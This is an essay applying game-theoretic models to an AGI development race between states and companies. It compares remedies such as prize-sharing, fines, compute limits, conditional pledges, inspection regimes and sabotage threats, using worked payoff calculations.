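Some proposals for AGI create a safe equilibrium where none exists, and others help players choose one that already exists. In the running RAND example, restraint is an equilibrium if the shared cost c is above 16, and it is the better choice for a country unsure what its rival will do if c is above 32. All results below for this example are our own calculations.

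### Insuring the side that holds back

The closest counterpart to deposit insurance would be a promise to compensate a country that held back while its rival raced. This would reduce the preemptive incentive but not the predatory one.

| Shared cost c | Compensation | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | −8 | +16 | Two equilibria, racing the better bet |
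| 24 | 10 | −8 | +6 | Two equilibria, restraint the better bet |
| 24 | 20 | −8 | −4 | Restraint only |
| 10 | 10 | +6 | +6 | Racing only |
| 10 | 20 | +6 | −4 | Chicken |

When c is 24, a promise of 20 in compensation stops both countries from racing, so nobody has to pay it. When c is 10, no promise of compensation can produce mutual restraint. If the compensation is generous enough, each country would like to race while the other stays behind and collects it.

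A government could offer such insurance to companies, for example by reserving computing power for a developer that falls behind while following safety rules. States have no equivalent insurer. Allies could promise to share their AGI with a country that held back, but they would have to keep that promise after a hostile rival had won. If James Fearon is right that AGI would not let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival, nuclear forces already provide some insurance, because they limit what a country can lose by coming second.

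A deposit insurer has to pay out when a bank's investments have failed, and the guarantor likewise has to honor its promise if the rival is committed to racing. The promise may still be worth making, because it stops fear of that rival from spreading to everyone else.

### Sharing the prize and penalising haste

Both incentives in the RAND model shrink as the gap between the values of first and second place narrows. Raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 halves that gap, so the two thresholds for c fall from 16 and 32 to 8 and 16.

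The winner could halve the gap by giving up 20 instead of 40. Handing that 20 to the runner-up leaves first place worth 80 and second place worth 40.

| Winner hands over | Restraint is an equilibrium if c is above | Restraint is the better bet if c is above | Result when c is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 | Racing only |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | Racing only |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | Two equilibria, racing the better bet |
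| 30 | 4 | 8 | Two equilibria, restraint the better bet |

David Tan recommends such sharing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, through a "windfall clause" that redistributes AGI profits. In the earlier illustration of his model, AGI was worth 60, deployment cost 10 and the chance of safe AGI was 50 per cent. With those numbers, we calculate that a player stops wanting to deploy first once the follower's share exceeds a third. Tan also gives a formula for the share that would delay deployment until the two sides jointly gained from it. If each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, that share is about 45 per cent, and it approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse.

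A promise to share the prize is hard to trust because the winner decides whether to keep it after winning. If AGI brings the dominance that makes second place so unattractive, it also lets the winner break that promise. Sharing is more believable if it starts early, through joint ownership or access to each other's models. Some companies already have such ties. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would get a small part of the prize if Anthropic won.

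Unlike the shared cost c, a fine falls only on countries that race, so it can deter a country from joining a race as well as from starting one. With c at 10, a fine above 6 makes restraint an equilibrium. A fine above 11 makes restraint the better choice for a country that thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back, and one above 16 removes the racing equilibrium.

Tan proposes that developers deposit collateral before they deploy AGI and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The collateral must be collected in advance because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. He calculates that it would need to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, and acknowledges that nobody could post that much. Smaller sums still help. In the illustration, 40 is enough to remove the reason to deploy first, by our calculation from his formula,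 although the full rule requires 200.

By our calculation, the full amount would move the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, whereas he argues that it would close the region. With 200 at stake, a player would still deploy at a loss to itself if AGI were worth between 220 and 320. But the two sides would no longer lose in total, not counting the forfeited collateral.

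Nobody can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine companies. Limits on computing power are easier to impose from outside, since few manufacturers make advanced chips. If a limit meant that a country racing alone raised its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, rather than to 70, the thresholds for c would fall to 4 and 8.

Such limits can backfire among companies, because safety research also needs computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, extra resources can make a race safer when there are few developers. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris. In the model, a cautious government project could also help, both by reaching AGI more safely and by encouraging private developers to take more care.

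National rules carry a further risk if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's calibration, two rules make the leading country's programme safer but raise the worldwide probability of catastrophe. One caps the risk a developer may run each month, and the other delays the use of new models in research, much as Amodei has proposed. Both slow the leader late in the process, when its rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Gan finds that spreading the delay over the whole period avoids this problem.

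### Why safety research can start a race

Nearly everyone in this debate supports faster safety research, but it can either start a race or reduce the harm from one already under way. If the research makes hastily built AGI less dangerous, it lowers c. Suppose c falls from 40 to 28. Racing then replaces restraint as the better bet, so two countries that were losing nothing each lose 28. If c instead falls from 24 to 6, the countries were probably racing anyway, and each loses 18 less.

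Faster safety research also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model this at least offsets the reduced danger of racing, so faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain. The result holds if danger does not rise ever more steeply as capability moves ahead of safety. RAND's model leaves out this benefit because holding back in that model is unrelated to the speed of safety research.

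Research that makes a pause more productive helps more reliably than research that makes rushing more tolerable. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, cooperation lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, because this increases the value of the pause and reduces the gain from breaking it secretly.

### Promises that wait for other promises

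A developer that slows down alone risks the worst outcome in the game, but it can avoid this by signing a pledge that takes effect only when its rivals have signed. With c at 24, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country, mutual racing is worth 36, and holding back alone is worth 20. A country that signs a conditional pledge gets 60 if the other signs and otherwise gets the 36 it would have had anyway, so it can sign without being confident that its rival will.

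If c is 10, both countries would also sign the pledge, but each would then gain 6 by cheating, so the pledge would need a penalty larger than 6. A signature therefore doesn't show which game the countries are in, although their behavior after the pledge takes effect might.

For decades, treaties have required a minimum set of countries to ratify them before taking effect, with mixed results. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took effect once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect. If an AI pledge required every developer in the world to join before it took effect, any one of them could block it, but starting with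 only American companies would leave them exposed to competition from developers elsewhere.

A developer can also be the first to commit to more safety and less speed, and hope that the others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if the commitment is convincing, competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off (UChicago Harris summarises the result). A competitor facing a slower rival has less to lose by moving some resources from speed to safety.

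In the RAND example, whether a country gains by committing first to hold back depends on c. When c is 24, a rival that sees an irreversible commitment does better by holding back too, so both countries get 60. If they would otherwise race, the first country should commit even if it thinks the rival is only 40 per cent likely to follow. If both had to choose at the same time, it would need to be 67 per cent confident that the rival would hold back before doing so itself. When c is 10, the rival races, and the country that committed gets 34 instead of the 50 it could have had.

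The commitment must be hard to reverse and easy to see. Anthropic's delay in November, described earlier, is visible to the evaluators inside the company, but Anthropic can end it at any time. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more radical promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. That would lower both incentives if rivals believed it, but OpenAI decides for itself whether another project qualifies.

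American competition law makes joint pledges harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to delay better products could look like a cartel. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public.

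Companies have ways to slow down despite antitrust law. Each can slow down on its own, they can jointly ask the government for rules, or Congress can grant them an exemption. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, while the other options need the government's cooperation.

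### How long can a race stay secret?

Repeated play can sustain restraint if players punish cheating, but they have to notice it first. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long detection can take before pacing breaks down. A firm sees its rival's newest models only after a lag L, and it can never win back the lead that a cheating rival builds during that time.

Their Proposition 4 distinguishes three cases. If the effective hazard (the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster) is below the lower cutoff from the earlier section, firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, because racing is unattractive even if it goes undetected. If it is between the two, and the danger never rises above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing only for lags up to L*, the lag at which racing in secret is worth exactly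 as much as pacing.

Using the earlier parameters and a constant rate of disaster above the safety threshold, we calculate these limits:

| Effective hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives, as a share of the average time before a race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

If a race would bring disaster after two years on average, a hazard of 0.9 allows a lag of about 13 months in detecting cheating. The firms in this example are very impatient, and halving their discount rate would more than double the allowable lag. Good monitoring matters most when the danger is moderate, because great danger deters cheating by itself.

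Shorter lags keep the safe equilibrium available but don't ensure that firms choose it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this model, so two firms may still race even when each can see what the other is doing.

Modest increases in monitoring speed can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but are unsure whether their rival is rational. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When news travels slowly, firms lose a lot by waiting for confirmation, so they may stop immediately. Somewhat faster news reduces that loss enough to destroy this equilibrium. Very fast news restores it, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow almost at once. Agreeing on a date for everyone to stop would reduce the temptation to wait.

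Tan raises a more serious objection. He argues that verification calms the race during development but causes panic near the end. A leader that knows its rival is far from being able to deploy AGI can wait until deployment is worth the risk. But a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues this in prose and does not derive it from his model, but the reasoning follows from his assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

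In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that cheats gains a larger share of profits, but the race has no finish line, so its rival always has time to respond. In Tan's model, the laggard has no later chance to respond. Both conclusions can hold in the same race, where monitoring is useful until a lead as long as the response time would be enough to win. Gan reaches a similar condition for two equally capable countries, whose agreement holds only if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

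A verified pause is therefore safer if it begins well before anyone can build AGI. Once both sides are close, monitoring is not enough unless coming second is also bearable, so Tan would combine it with prize-sharing.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed proposal for such a pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, train AI only in audited clusters, and open its research to the other.

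Sixty months is far longer than the 18.9 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. The example also assumes that the follower has less computing power than the leader. If they had the same amount, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The values are illustrative, but they show that Plan A would need much cheaper inspection, or a way to stop computing power from growing during the pause.

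*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. The proposed measures include monitoring sites by satellite in visible and infrared light. Satellite images can reveal a large new data centre by its size and its cooling and power equipment, but not whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to show where its chips are, but their location would not show what they are being used for either.

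Research is harder to inspect than data centres, because developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) was still exploring possible methods. Verification between companies is further along, since METR has already worked inside Anthropic, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered the other comparable access.

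Inspection also gives away secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, but his model leaves out this risk. The risk could be large in AI, because an inspector who understands a training run well enough to judge it may learn how to repeat it. Methods that reveal only whether a rule has been broken would therefore be better than full access, if engineers can make them reliable.

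### The threat to destroy data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and the AI Futures Project's plan both describe how the threat of sabotage might sustain cooperation, as Fudenberg and Koh note. A state that tried to race ahead would expect its rival to disable or destroy its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

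Such a threat can create a safe equilibrium. With c at 10, a country gains 6 by racing alone, but it loses 14 if it also expects sabotage to reduce its payoff by 20. However, a country that can retaliate can also strike first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that weapons can make peace harder to sustain when they leave the side that waits worse off. The next table applies their reasoning to the RAND example with c at 24.

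| | Retaliation costs a lone racer | A first strike costs a country that waits | Loss from starting a race | Gain from joining one | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sabotage** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | Racing |
| **Retaliation survives a first strike** | 20 | 5 | 28 | 21 | Restraint |
| **A first strike disables retaliation** | 5 | 20 | 13 | 36 | Racing |

Nuclear submarines made retaliation hard to prevent. Cyberweapons may be closer to the last row, because a hidden flaw in a rival's systems is useful only until the rival repairs it, so a state has reason to use it early. Missiles aimed at data centres would remain usable for longer, but firing them could start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat hard to believe.

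The threat also depends on monitoring. A state has to know when its rival has crossed the line and convince the rival that it won't strike before then. If it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary use, it may attack a country that was holding back. Countries without this intelligence would do better to threaten to start racing again, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

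### Reassure quietly or in public?

Baliga and Sjöström showed with a model that words alone can prevent some races caused by doubt about motives. Costly messages can do more, but their effect depends on who hears them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet repeatedly in a coordination game. Each group is either normal, and prefers peace if it feels safe, or bad, and always chooses conflict. Players remember only whether the last encounter looked peaceful, and they sometimes misread it. Before each encounter, one side can send the other a private, costly reassurance.

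In the equilibrium studied, normal players send the message only after an encounter that looked hostile, and even then only sometimes. Sending it must require enough sacrifice to keep too many bad players from copying it, but not so much that nobody sends it.

Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack gains the attacker 0.5 and loses the victim 0.5, and an alarmed player thinks the other group is 60 per cent likely to be bad. We calculate from their formulas that a message that lowers the sender's payoff by 0.2 persuades a normal recipient two-thirds of the time, and that nobody gives up more than 0.4 to send one.

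Private reassurance makes conflict less likely to begin, but in this model it does not shorten a conflict that has begun. Conflict between normal groups ends only when someone mistakes aggression for peace. If that happens a tenth of the time, conflicts last ten rounds on average.

In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, some messages leak, together with what happened next. If the first leaked reassurance succeeds, everyone may take it as proof that peace works and keep the peace permanently. If it fails, everyone may ignore later offers and never stop fighting. Both patterns are equilibria no matter how rarely messages leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better if institutions can get people to forgive past failures after one public success, and that private channels are better otherwise.

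The companies that endorsed slower AI development in September did so publicly from the start. If one of them now visibly accelerated, later offers to slow down from any of them would be harder to believe. Private talks avoid that risk, but they cannot create the common knowledge that restraint may need. Rivals could get some of both advantages by privately arranging and verifying a first slowdown, then announcing it once it has succeeded.

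### Where reassurance cannot help

When c is 10 in the one-shot game, a country still gains 6 by racing, even if reassurance, inspections and hotlines can make it certain of its rival's restraint. With these payoffs, monitoring helps only if the game is repeated and the threat of retaliation outweighs the gain from cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's result for low hazards shows that sometimes no amount of monitoring is enough. Restraint then requires different payoffs or evidence that convinces the players they have underestimated the danger.

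Nobody yet knows which game the developers are in, and the US and Chinese governments may disagree about it. That favours prize-sharing and penalties, which work in both games. These are also the hardest measures to agree on, so easier ones are worth trying first, as long as testing them doesn't require anyone to take a large unilateral risk.

| Intervention | What it changes | Can it create a safe equilibrium? | Can it help players choose one? | Main weakness |
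|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the prize | Lowers both incentives | Yes | Yes | The winner may not pay |
| Compensating those who held back | Lowers the preemptive incentive | No | Yes | States have no guarantor |
| Fines and liability | Lower both incentives | Yes | Yes | Nobody can fine a great power |
| Limits on computing power | Lower both incentives | Yes | Yes | May starve safety research |
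| Faster safety research | Lowers the shared danger and the cost of waiting | Sometimes | Sometimes | Can make racing look acceptable |
| Conditional pledges | Remove the risk of holding back alone | Only with enforcement | Yes | Hold-outs and competition law |
| Committing first | Shows rivals what one player will do | No | Yes | Disastrous if rivals race anyway |
| Monitoring | Shortens the time for secret racing | Yes, if retaliation is quick and costly enough | Not by itself | May cause a sprint near the end |
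| Threat of sabotage | Lowers the predatory incentive but can raise the preemptive one | Yes | Only if retaliation survives a first strike | Could start a war |
| Private reassurance | Information about motives | No | Yes | Creates no common knowledge |
| Public pledges | Shared expectations | No | Yes | A visible failure may harden distrust |
| Public evidence of danger | Shared information about c | Yes, if players had underestimated it | Yes, if they were racing out of fear | May unsettle restraint that already exists |
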